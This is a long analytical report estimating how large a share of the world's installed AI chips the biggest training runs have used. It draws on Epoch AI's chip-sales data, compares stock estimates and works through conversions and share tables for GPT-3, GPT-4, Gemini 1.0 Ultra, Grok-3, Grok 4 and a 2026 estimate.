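# The largest AI training run as a share of the world's AI compute

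## What the fraction measures

The largest training run's share of the world's AI compute, or computing capacity, is the fraction of all installed AI chips that one developer uses to train a single new model. It helps show how much larger the biggest AI models can still become and how many companies can build one at the same time. Neither the AI laboratories nor the institutes that track them appear to publish this fraction regularly, so it has to be calculated by dividing an estimate of the chips in the run by an estimate of the chips in the world. Both estimates rest on partial evidence.

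### Runs, chips and units

A training run is one continuous effort to produce one model, which starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the developer's computers pass huge amounts of text through the model, measure how badly it predicts each next piece, and adjust the parameters to reduce the error. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software reinforces whatever scored well. Published figures do not always cover both stages. Epoch AI, a research institute whose databases supply many of the public figures on this subject, includes pretraining in a model's training compute but records finetuning, the further training of an already trained model, in a separate column.

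Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition, and AI chips are processors that carry out huge numbers of these operations in parallel. Nvidia designs the most widely used ones, and Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design their own. Together these five companies had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

The speed of a chip is a rate, measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single multiplication or addition. The size of a training run is the total number of operations, measured in FLOP. The world's supply of chips is a stock, the number that exist on a given date. For cars, the equivalent quantities are speed, distance driven and the number of cars on the road. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP could use a few chips for a long time or many chips for a short time, and it is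 impossible to tell which from the total alone.

AI compute is usually measured in H100-equivalents (H100e) rather than numbers of chips, because a new chip may do several times the work of an old one. The unit is based on the Nvidia H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* takes the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, divides it by the H100's figure and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them equal 2.3 million H100e. When Epoch AI published *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, cumulative sales came to more than 15 million H100e. The installed stock is somewhat smaller, since some chips have not yet been installed in a data centre and some old ones have been taken out of service.

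H100e measures a chip's theoretical arithmetic speed, but real work also depends on memory and on the links between chips. The difference between theoretical and real performance is largest in inference, the running of finished models for users. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the world's 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for inference by AI agents grew 4.6-fold. The Russian technology site ixbt.com, in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), explains this by comparing single chips. In Epoch AI's model, one Nvidia GB300 does eight times the agent work of the older H200, a far bigger lead than its peak arithmetic would suggest. Arithmetic is the more natural measure of a training run's share, but it is a poorer guide to how many users the remaining chips could serve.

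### Three shares that can disagree

The main measure here is the occupancy share: the H100e in use by one run, divided by the installed stock at that time. It describes a moment. The annual capacity share is the run's training compute divided by what the whole stock could perform in a year at the same utilisation, meaning the same fraction of peak speed. It takes account of how long the run lasted. As long as the stock does not change much during the year, the two have a simple relation:

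annual capacity share = occupancy share × (length of the run ÷ one year)

The largest model share has a different denominator. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) defines it as the largest run's training compute divided by the training compute of all models from that year, and uses it as a rough gauge of concentration. If the largest run took 50% of the total, at most two developers could have trained a model of that size, compared with twenty if it took 5%. The paper's historical values come from a database of notable models, so they exclude failed runs, experiments and the compute used to serve users.

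The three measures can differ widely for the same training run. Suppose the world has 1 million H100e, and one developer uses 100,000 of them for 36.5 days. The run's occupancy share is 10%. Its annual capacity share is 1%, because it used a tenth of the chips for a tenth of the year. If all the other models released that year needed as much training compute in total as this one, its largest model share is 50%. All three figures are correct, but none is enough on its own to show that training released models took only 2% of the world's capacity that year (1% for this model and 1% for the others).

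Occupancy share and annual capacity share differ mainly because of duration. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could perform 23 runs the size of GPT-4's in a month. OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, for 90 to 100 days. If one such run could spread over the entire site without loss, it would finish in about 1.3 days (30 days divided by 23). It would occupy some 70 times as many H100e as on the original schedule, but its annual capacity share would not change. A high occupancy share can therefore result from a developer's choice to train quickly.

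### From FLOP to chips

Developers seldom disclose how many chips a run used. Outsiders more often have an estimate of its training compute, and they can convert that total into chips:

H100e in use = training compute ÷ (duration in seconds × utilisation × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s)

The last term is the H100's approximate peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists xAI's Colossus at 200,000 chips, all H100s or the closely related H200s, and 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Dividing the total speed by the number of chips gives this term, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip.

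Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the run achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from their own memory or for results from other chips over the network. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* suggests 30% for large language models. Epoch AI's later database documentation gives 30 to 50% as typical of large runs spread over many chips, and some developers have reported more, including Google, which reached 56.5% with its LaMDA model. Where no figure has been reported, 30 to 40% is a common assumption.

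The usual estimate of GPT-4's training compute is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the run lasted 95 days (8.2 million seconds), the middle of the reported range, and utilisation was 35%, each H100e would contribute 8.2 × 10⁶ × 0.35 × 10¹⁵, or about 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. Dividing the total by this gives roughly 7,000 H100e. Other assumptions change the result as follows (all figures are calculated).

| Duration | Utilisation | Number format | H100e in use |
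|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 30% | 16-bit | 8,600 |
| 95 days | 35% | 16-bit | 7,000 |
| 100 days | 40% | 16-bit | 5,800 |
| 95 days | 35% | 8-bit | 3,500 |

GPT-4 was trained on chips older than the H100. In 2023 the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis reported, without confirmation from OpenAI, that the run used about 25,000 A100s, the previous generation of Nvidia chip. An A100 has a 16-bit peak of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. With that figure in place of 10¹⁵, the formula gives about 22,000 A100s, about 11% below the reported number. If the run did use 25,000 A100s for 95 days, its utilisation was 31%, which is within the normal range.

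The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI derives its own figure for GPT-4's compute from secondhand reports of the run's duration and hardware. The check is therefore partly circular and shows little more than that the numbers are consistent with one another. Epoch AI typically classes such estimates as speculative, meaning that the 90% interval spans a factor of about 31 in either direction. The evidence is stronger when a developer has published the number of parameters and the amount of training text. For each token (a word or piece of a word), training requires about two operations per parameter on the forward pass through the model and four on the backward pass, so training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens. That total does not depend on any report about chips, so the conversion becomes a real inference.

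Numerical precision is the setting most likely to cause a twofold error. Chips can store each number in 32, 16, 8 or even 4 bits, and halving the bits roughly doubles the speed. An H100 reaches about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, so a run of the same size in that format needs half as many chips, as the last row of the table shows. The 16-bit rows apply to GPT-4, and Lee also uses 16-bit performance to match the original training setting. The format of newer runs is harder to determine. Pilz and colleagues describe a shift from 32-bit to 16-bit training, and in part to 8-bit, between 2019 and 2025, and a developer that does not disclose its chip count may not disclose its number format either.

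None of this affects the H100e scale, although its definition uses 8-bit speeds. The ratio between two chips' speeds is usually about the same in 8-bit and 16-bit formats, provided both chips are rated in the same one. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025), which applies the same conversion formula to Brazil and Mexico, rates the H100 at its 8-bit speed and the A100 at its 16-bit speed. One H100 therefore counts as 6.4 A100s in that paper, whereas the ratio at equal precision works out to about 3.2.

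### Why the share can rise

A run takes place inside a developer's wider pool of chips, and the occupancy share splits accordingly into two factors:

occupancy share = developer share × run's share of developer compute

The developer share is the fraction of the installed stock that one developer uses for all purposes. The other factor is the fraction of those chips that its largest run uses. The developer's own chip count cancels when the two are multiplied, so the equation is true by definition. The developer share counts chips used rather than owned, because several leading developers rent much of their capacity from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) distinguishes use from ownership for this reason. The data series it describes, which *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announced in September, covers five of the top developers.

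A developer's share of the world's chips and the fraction of those chips it gives to its largest run can change independently. If a developer has 10% of the world's chips and gives half of them to its largest run, its occupancy share is 5%. That share doubles to 10% if the developer doubles its part of the world's stock and still gives half to the run, or if it keeps the same part and puts every chip into the run. In the first case, it has outgrown other buyers of chips. In the second, it has stopped experiments and stopped serving customers during the run, which few companies could sustain, and it can't raise the share any further this way. The two factors can also cancel out. If the developer doubles its part of the stock but halves the fraction it gives to the run, its occupancy share stays the same. A rising or flat share is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how each factor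 changed.

The fraction should rise if training compute keeps growing faster than the world's AI capacity. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. The world's 8-bit capacity grows 2.6 times a year, so at these rates the largest run's annual capacity share would nearly double every year (arithmetic). Occupancy need not rise as fast, because a run can use more FLOP without using more chips. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5 times a year, while the training compute of the largest runs grew four to five times. Longer runs, higher utilisation, lower precision and the use of several sites at once can all help make up such a difference, but most of these have limits. A run that lasts too long delays the model, utilisation cannot pass 100%,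 and Epoch AI judges that developers had already captured most of the easy gains from lower precision by 2025.

The share cannot exceed 100%, and other users would run short of chips long before it got there. The largest training runs can keep growing faster than the world's stock of AI chips only if a few users take a larger part of that stock. Otherwise, the growth of the runs must slow.

Some analysts expect a few developers to take a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* names OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies to watch. Others expect that the largest runs will eventually be able to grow no faster than the supply of chips. Still others think the largest run has become the wrong thing to watch, because developers now put most of their compute into experiments, smaller runs and serving users.

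## How much AI compute the world has, and how fast it grows

The main public estimate of the world's AI compute comes from Epoch AI, which divides chip makers' revenue by chip prices to estimate how many chips they sold, then converts that number to H100e. Nobody keeps a register of the world's AI chips, and chip makers rarely publish how many they sell, but most of them publish revenue every quarter, and journalists and analysts report prices.

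### From revenue to chips

The procedure differs between designers, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the most detail on Nvidia. It starts with Nvidia's revenue from AI computing hardware, which rose from $38.9 billion in the fiscal year to January 2024 to $102.3 billion the following year, and removes 1 to 5% for software and cloud services. It then splits each quarter's revenue between chip models, using executives' remarks from Nvidia's results presentations, and divides each part by an average price to estimate chip sales. For example, it estimates that in the second quarter of 2025 Nvidia sold about $16.1 billion of B200s, which belong to Blackwell, the generation after the H100. At $37,000 each, that is about 436,000 chips. Each B200 counts as 2.5 H100e, so these sales added 1.1 million H100e.

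Prices are the weak point of this estimate, since reported prices for the H100 alone range from about $20,000 to $40,000. Epoch AI can check its result against the total shipments outside China up to October 2025 that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed. He gave 4 million chips of the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwells, while Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Converting both to H100e gives 10.7 million for the model and 11.6 million for Huang's figures, so the model's total is about 8% lower.

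Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, which reports its AI revenue. Epoch AI subtracts Broadcom's sales of networking equipment and its sales to other customers, which leaves roughly $12 billion in TPU revenue for 2025. It estimates the price of a TPU from the manufacturing cost and Broadcom's profit margin. At a 60% margin, for example, a chip that costs $1,000 to make would sell for $2,500. Epoch AI relies largely on conversations with experts to divide sales between TPU generations, and this division strongly affects the estimate of total computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, a revision of the division and the margins in January 2026 raised the estimated computing power of all TPUs by 36%, but the estimated number of chips by only 5%.

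The estimate for Amazon has changed the most. Epoch AI first inferred from data centre evidence that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, then cut the figure to 1.4 million in March 2026, after Amazon disclosed its own count. The cut removes about 0.7 million H100e, or about 4% of the world total (our calculation). Epoch AI's quarterly table of January 2026 predates the cut, so we subtracted the difference from the totals below for 2024 onwards.

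Epoch AI relies on outside analysts for its Huawei figures, and they disagree. The investment firm Bernstein estimates that Huawei produced 350,000 units of its main AI chip, the 910C, in 2025, while SemiAnalysis estimates 653,000. Epoch AI uses 600,000. The choice hardly affects the world total, because all of Huawei's AI chips supplied only about 4% of the H100e added that year (arithmetic).

### What the count leaves out

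Epoch AI's series begins in 2022 for Nvidia, in late 2022 for Google and in 2024 for the other designers. It does not cover Meta's and Microsoft's own chips, or those of Intel and start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq. Epoch AI judges that these make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. The series also excludes consumer graphics cards, which are poorly suited to large training runs. Nvidia's sales of gaming and other chips are small, since close to 90% of its revenue comes from data centres.

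The series also doesn't subtract chips that have been retired. AI chips probably last three to six years, and most of the stock is newer than that. Even if owners had scrapped every chip sold before 2024, the total at the end of 2025 would be only 8% lower (arithmetic).

Smuggling has little effect on the world total, because the count includes each chip when its maker records the first sale, though it may place smuggled chips in the wrong country. Trade figures in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* are consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025. At about $35,000 per H100 in a finished server, $3 billion buys roughly 90,000 H100e, less than 1% of the world's stock.

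### Chips sold and chips running

Epoch AI's first release, dated 8 January 2026, gave a total of more than 15 million H100e, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The Nvidia accounts used for that total ended in October 2025. With the rest of 2025 included, sales reached about 20 million H100e.

Not all of these chips were running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives two scenarios for the end of 2025: 16 million H100e in operation if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. One quarter makes such a large difference because sales are growing so fast. About a fifth of all the computing power sold by the end of 2025 was sold in the last three months of that year (arithmetic). The cloud company CoreWeave reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and only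 weeks by the end of the year. But Nvidia may record a sale when a server manufacturer takes the chip, well before a cloud company receives it, so the full delay can be longer.

Cumulative sales rose from about 16 million to 20 million H100e in the fourth quarter of 2025, an increase of about 4 million. Epoch AI estimates that the amount added each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year, or 26% a quarter. Extrapolating at that rate gives sales of 5.0, 6.3 and 7.9 million H100e in the first three quarters of 2026, and cumulative sales of about 31 million by the middle of the year and 39 million by the end of September. If installation takes a quarter, about 25 million and 31 million H100e were running on those dates.

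A second method gives nearly the same estimate. If capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, the 12.2 million H100e sold by mid-2025 become 32 million by mid-2026. Both methods use the same sales data, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the estimate is accurate. Shipments of Google's TPUs grew at a similar rate. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026, 2.5 times the 0.8 million in its table for a year earlier.

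### The stock in mid-2022

The early part of the series is much less reliable. For mid-2022, Epoch AI's table includes only 0.12 million H100e, all of them A100s sold since the end of January. It omits everything older, including 20 months of A100 sales, the V100s Nvidia sold before them and every TPU Google had installed. The omission is trivial for 2025, but the missing chips could be most of the 2022 stock.

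The missing A100 sales can be estimated only roughly, from the first months of the table, when Nvidia sold about 75,000 A100s a month. If sales had climbed steadily to that rate from zero in June 2020, when the A100 first shipped, Nvidia would have sold 750,000 by the end of January 2022, or 1.5 million if sales had run at that rate from the start. An A100 is worth 0.315 H100e, so the missing chips come to between 0.24 and 0.47 million H100e. The lower part of that range is more plausible, since new chips rarely sell at full volume from the first month.

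V100s and early TPUs add less. A V100 reaches about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and has no faster 8-bit mode, so it counts as a sixteenth of an H100 on Epoch AI's 8-bit scale. A million of them would add 0.06 million H100e. TPU sales in early 2023 ran at about 25,000 H100e a quarter, and two years at that rate would add 0.2 million. That is probably an overestimate for a period when Google was buying fewer and slower chips.

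As a rough check on the TPU figures, an older Epoch AI estimate put Google's TPUs at at least 600,000 H100e, according to The Decoder's *Google's TPU chips give it the world's largest AI computing power*. The estimate probably dates from summer or autumn 2024, since Epoch AI's notes on counting chips by company cite Nvidia results for the quarter to July 2024. The later sales table reaches 470,000 H100e of TPUs by June 2024 and 650,000 by September. The table could therefore be missing perhaps 100,000 H100e of earlier TPUs, but there is no sign that it is missing many more.

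Adding these pieces to the recorded sales gives a central estimate of about 0.5 million H100e running in mid-2022, within a range of 0.3 to 1.0 million. The H100e scale adds some further uncertainty because developers then trained in 16-bit arithmetic, and V100s and the TPUs of the time count for twice as much against an H100 in that format. Using 16-bit performance would raise the central estimate by roughly 0.1 million.

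The choice of baseline matters because the runs of the time were small. A run on 8,000 H100e, about the size of GPT-4's, would take 7% of the world's stock if the stock was 0.12 million H100e, as in Epoch AI's table, 1.6% if it was 0.5 million, and 0.8% if it was 1 million. If a run in 2026 took 3% of the world's stock, the share would have fallen by more than half with the 0.12 million baseline, but nearly doubled with the 0.5 million baseline.

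Dean (2025) gives higher estimates in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Dean put the stock at 4 million H100e at the end of 2023 and 8.5 million at the end of 2024, compared with Epoch AI's cumulative sales of 1.6 and 6.7 million. The two sets of figures are only partly independent, because Dean uses Epoch AI's trend for chip efficiency and compares his company totals with Epoch AI's older ranges.

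Dean and Epoch AI differ more on older chips than on recent production. For 2024, Dean estimates that 5 million H100e were produced, and Epoch AI's table gives 5.2 million sold. For Nvidia in 2023, Dean has 1.2 million and Epoch AI 1.1 million. The gap is wider for other designers that year, at 0.8 million and 0.2 million respectively, but most of it comes from earlier years. If the stock was 4 million at the end of 2023 and the industry produced 2 million that year, about 2 million must have existed before 2023, compared with 0.3 million in Epoch AI's series.

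A mid-2022 stock near 2 million H100e is unlikely, given Nvidia's revenue. It would equal 6.3 million A100s. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's entire AI computing revenue for the fiscal year to January 2023 at $11.3 billion, which would buy about 940,000 A100s at $12,000 each, or 0.3 million H100e. At that rate, Nvidia would have needed nearly seven years to sell 2 million H100e, and the A100 had been on the market for only two and a half. V100s don't explain the gap, because Dean counts only chips at roughly the A100's level or better. His figure for the end of 2023 is therefore probably about double the true one.

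By contrast, his forecast of 18 million H100e for the end of 2025 was slightly low. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by then.

### Growth in sales and growth in the stock

Epoch AI has published several growth rates that look like competing answers to one question. They measure different things over different periods.

| Published | What grew | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier estimate | Computing power of Nvidia chips alone | Starts before the 2023 surge | 2.3x |
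| January 2026 | Computing power sold each quarter | 2022 to 2025 | 3.3x |
| May 2026 | Total stock | 2025 | About 3x |
| May 2026 | Computing power newly installed in a year | 2025 against 2024 | 2.7x |
| 29 October 2026 | Computing power sold each quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5x |
| 18 November 2026 | Total 8-bit capacity | Latest year | 2.6x |
| 18 November 2026 | Capacity for inference by AI agents | Latest year | 4.6x |

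Epoch AI presents the 3.3x figure as the growth of total available capacity, but it fitted the trend to quarterly sales, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The figure also averages two periods with different growth rates. Quarterly additions grew about sixfold in 2023, when the H100 came into wide use after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth is slowing further, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July 2026 quarter.

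Sales and stock grow at different rates because the stock includes everything sold before. Over a year, if few chips retire:

growth of the stock = 1 + (chips added during the year ÷ chips already there)

In this formula, growth depends on sales relative to the existing stock, so the same sales mean faster growth when the stock is smaller. The next table applies the formula to Epoch AI's series, in millions of H100e. The last column adds 0.45 million H100e, the central estimate above, for chips sold before the series began. All figures are calculated.

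| Year | Sold in the year | Total sold by year-end | Growth in annual sales | Growth in total | Growth in total with older chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.28 | 0.28 | – | – | – |
| 2023 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 4.6x | 5.6x | 2.8x |
| 2024 | 5.2 | 6.7 | 4.0x | 4.3x | 3.6x |
| 2025 | 13.3 | 20 | 2.6x | 3.0x | 2.8x |

In 2023 the recorded total grew 5.6-fold, mostly because the record had just begun. With the older chips included, the stock grew 2.8-fold, well below the growth in sales. By 2025 the older chips make little difference to the growth rate. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at the same rate. This is why the 2.5x and 2.6x figures for 2026 are so close, even though one is for sales and the other is for the total.

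The baseline also affects the apparent growth rate over the whole period. An increase from 0.12 million H100e in mid-2022 to 31 million sold by mid-2026 suggests that the total grew fourfold a year. An increase from 0.5 million running to 25 million running over the same period works out to about 2.7-fold a year. Training compute grew fivefold a year, so a stock that quadrupled every year would nearly have kept up, while one that grew 2.7-fold would have fallen far behind.

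The 4.6x figure applies only to inference, so 2.5 to 2.6 times a year is the best current growth rate to compare with training runs. Rapidly rising spending on chips and data centres has sustained that growth so far.

### The stock by year

The table below shows the installed stock in millions of H100e, calculated from Epoch AI's estimates. Chips are assumed to take two quarters to install in the low column, one quarter in the central column and no time in the high column. The high column also includes chips from designers outside Epoch AI's series, assumed to be 10% of the world total. Up to the end of 2024, the low, central and high columns include 0.3, 0.45 and 0.8 million H100e of chips sold before the series began. Later figures leave these chips out because by then they are too old and too few to matter.

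The range does not cover errors in Epoch AI's prices, which could change the Nvidia part by a further 15 to 20% if the prices were all too high or all too low. The figures for mid-2026 and the end of 2026 assume that quarterly sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year.

| Date | Low | Central | High | Dean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2022 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | – |
| End of 2022 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2 (implied) |
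| End of 2023 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 4 |
| End of 2024 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 8.4 | 8.5 |
| End of 2025 | 12 | 16 | 22 | 18 (forecast) |
| Mid-2026 | 20 | 25 | 35 | – |
| End of 2026 (projection) | 31 | 39 | 55 | 40 (forecast) |

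## The largest training runs and the share each one took

Since 2022, the largest training runs have probably each used 1% to 3% of the world's AI chips. The estimates are too rough to show whether that share is rising. Training compute has grown much faster than the stock of chips, but part of that growth came from longer runs, which don't require more chips.

### How much compute the largest runs used

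Epoch AI keeps a list of models that took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which had 33 entries in mid-2025. It calculated 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B (2024) from the parameter count and the amount of training text that Meta published. It estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI rates that estimate as high-precision, even though it relied on the available hardware, the training time and public statements. It rates its figure for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as low-precision.

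When a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI estimates the model's training compute from its test scores. For each benchmark (a standard test), it fits a curve relating score to compute, using models whose training compute is known. It then finds the compute that would normally produce the new model's score on each benchmark and takes the median. To check the method, Epoch AI applied it to models with known compute, leaving each one out of the fit in turn. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method gave 4.6 times the true figure for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 and about two-thirds of the true figure for Llama 3.1 405B.

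Training Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, released in December 2023, took an estimated 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on test scores and some known hardware details. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is more doubtful. Epoch AI lists it at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, one-seventh of the figure for Grok-3, which came out the same month. But in a note on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI treats GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 as models of a similar "next-generation" scale. If the low figure is right, xAI was far ahead of everyone else in early 2025, and the record for the largest known run since then depends on one company's choices.

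GPT-3 (2020) is too small for the list, but OpenAI reported that it has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Multiplying these numbers together and then by six gives a training compute of 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

### The share of each run

The next table shows each run's share, calculated by dividing the number of chips in the run by the stock of chips running at the time. The low end of each range uses the fewest chips and the largest stock, and the high end does the reverse.

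| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | Duration (days) | H100e in use | World stock (million H100e) | Occupancy share | Annual capacity share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 15–30 (assumed) | 200–600 | 0.1 (0.06–0.2) | 0.4% (0.1–1%) | 0.02% |
| GPT-4, 2022 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 90–100 | 7,900 | 0.5 (0.3–1.0) | 1.6% (0.6–2.9%) | 0.4% |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 (assumed) | 16,500 | 0.95 (0.6–1.8) | 1.7% (0.4–3.2%) | 0.5% |
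| Grok-3, 2024–25 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 150 (calculated) | 100,000 | 5.3 (3.9–8.4) | 1.9% (1.2–2.6%) | 0.8% |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 51 (calculated) | 200,000 | 7.8 (5.7–12) | 2.6% (1.7–3.5%) | 0.4% |
| Unconfirmed estimate, 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 100 (assumed) | 190,000 | 16 (12–22) | 1.2% (0.9–3.1%) | 0.3% |

The GPT-3 row is the least certain. OpenAI trained the model on V100s, and would have needed 3,000 to 10,000 of them at 20 to 30% utilisation over 15 to 30 days. The 2020 stock is projected back from mid-2022 using the 2.3-fold annual growth that Epoch AI estimates for Nvidia's chips, which makes it about a fifth of the mid-2022 stock. The estimated share could be wrong by a factor of three or more in either direction, though the true share was probably below GPT-4's.

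Most of the uncertainty in GPT-4's share comes from the estimate of the world's stock of AI compute. The reported 25,000 A100s equal 7,900 H100e, and the range for the share also allows for the 5,800 to 8,600 H100e that the formula gives under different assumptions.

Google trained Gemini 1.0 Ultra on TPUs. According to Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*, it used more of them than the 16,384 H100s used for Llama 3.1 405B, but Google did not report how many. The table therefore assumes 100 days at 35% utilisation. The low end of the range allows for the possibility that Google used its 2022 TPUs, which count for only about half as much on the H100e scale as they do in 16-bit arithmetic. If the training compute figure is too high or too low by a factor of 2.2, the central share would be 0.8% or 3.8%.

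Grok-3's chip count is more certain. Epoch AI dates the first 100,000 H100 equivalents at Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, to 2 September 2024, and the second 100,000 to 17 February 2025, 168 days later. A run of 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100s takes 152 days at 35% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, which just fits between those dates. At 30% it takes 177 days, which is too long, so xAI must have reached more than 30% utilisation, trained partly in 8-bit, or used some of the second batch of chips before the run ended.

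Meta disclosed how many chips it used to train Llama 3.1 405B, which makes the run a useful comparison even though it was not the largest of its time. The world's installed stock of AI chips grew from about 1.5 million H100 equivalents to 5.3 million during 2024. Meta's 16,384 H100s were 1.1% of that stock at the start of the year and 0.3% at the end. The run used less compute than Gemini 1.0 Ultra and came later, when the world had far more chips, so its share was clearly smaller.

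### Grok 4 step by step

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 246 million H100-hours, where one H100-hour is one chip running for an hour. This comes from what was known about Grok-3 and from assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up. Epoch AI warns that xAI's public statements are often vague and that the uncertainty is large.

Colossus had 200,000 chips by then. At 246 million chip-hours, the run would have taken 51 days if xAI used all of them, or 102 days if it used only 100,000.

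By the estimates in the previous section, about 6.7 million H100e were running at the end of March 2025 and about 9 million at the end of June. If the stock was 7.8 million, between those two figures, then 200,000 is 2.6% of it. The low and high estimates of the stock at that time, about 5.7 million and 12 million, give shares of 3.5% and 1.7%. Dean, writing in early 2025, put the stock at 10 million, which gives 2%.

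All these shares assume that xAI used all of Colossus for the run. It probably kept some chips for experiments and for serving users, so the central estimate of 2.6% is probably too high. With 100,000 chips, it would be 1.3%. The number of chips may also have changed during training. Epoch AI's compute totals for Grok-3 and Grok 4 differ by only 9%, which suggests that much of Grok 4's compute went to pretraining on the scale of Grok-3's, with reinforcement learning afterward. If pretraining used 100,000 chips and reinforcement learning used 200,000, the run's share of the world's compute was different in each stage.

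Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training took 246 million H100-hours and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 at full speed in 16-bit arithmetic performs 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so that many H100-hours could yield at most 8.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The two estimates therefore imply 56% utilisation, well above the usual 30 to 40%. In 8-bit arithmetic the peak is twice as high, which puts utilisation at 28%, slightly below the usual range. The most likely explanation is that xAI trained partly in 8-bit or that one of the estimates is wrong. At 35% utilisation in 16-bit, the run would have taken 83 days on 200,000 chips. Its occupancy share would still be 2.6%, but its annual capacity share would rise from 0.4% to 0.6%.

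### An unconfirmed estimate for 2026

The best available figure for the compute used to train a 2026 model is 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 2.6 times the compute used to train Grok 4. One forum author inferred this figure, and no developer has confirmed it. The author thinks Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 is the model most likely to have used that much.

The estimate starts from electric power. The leading AI companies each had 1 to 2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, and the author guesses that the largest pretraining run used about 300 megawatts. That is enough to power 200,000 H100s or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Over three months, 200,000 H100s running 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

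The number of chips is an input to this estimate, so converting the FLOP total back into chips only recovers the guess about power, provided the conversion uses the same number format. Over 100 days at 40% utilisation in 8-bit, each H100 performs 6.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the run needs about 190,000 of them, or 1.2% of the 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025.

If the developer trained in 16-bit, each chip would run at half the speed, so the same total would need about 380,000 H100e, or 2.4% of the stock. The 8-bit figure is the better central estimate because the forum's FLOP total already assumes 8-bit training.

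The share also depends on the run's date, which the author puts in late 2025. By mid-2026 the stock had reached about 25 million H100e, and 190,000 would have been less than 0.8% of that. Duration has just as strong an effect, since the same run would need half as many chips over 200 days as over 100. The 2026 row is therefore poor evidence that the share has fallen since Grok 4, though it does suggest that a run could be well over twice the size of Grok 4's and still take a smaller share of the world's chips.

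### Have the runs outgrown the stock?

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports fivefold annual growth in training compute, based on the five largest language models at any time. The compute used in the largest known runs grew at a similar pace, increasing about 1,600-fold between GPT-3 in mid-2020 and Grok 4 in July 2025, which works out to 4.2-fold a year. The stock of chips grew much more slowly, at about 2.7-fold a year from mid-2022 to mid-2026.

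This comparison overstates the growth in occupancy, which depends only on the number of chips and the speed of each chip. Epoch AI measured both, along with training time, for models that ranked among the ten largest at any time since 2018.

| Component | Growth per year | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 41% |
| Speed per chip | 1.41x | 27% |
| Training time | 1.53x | 33% |

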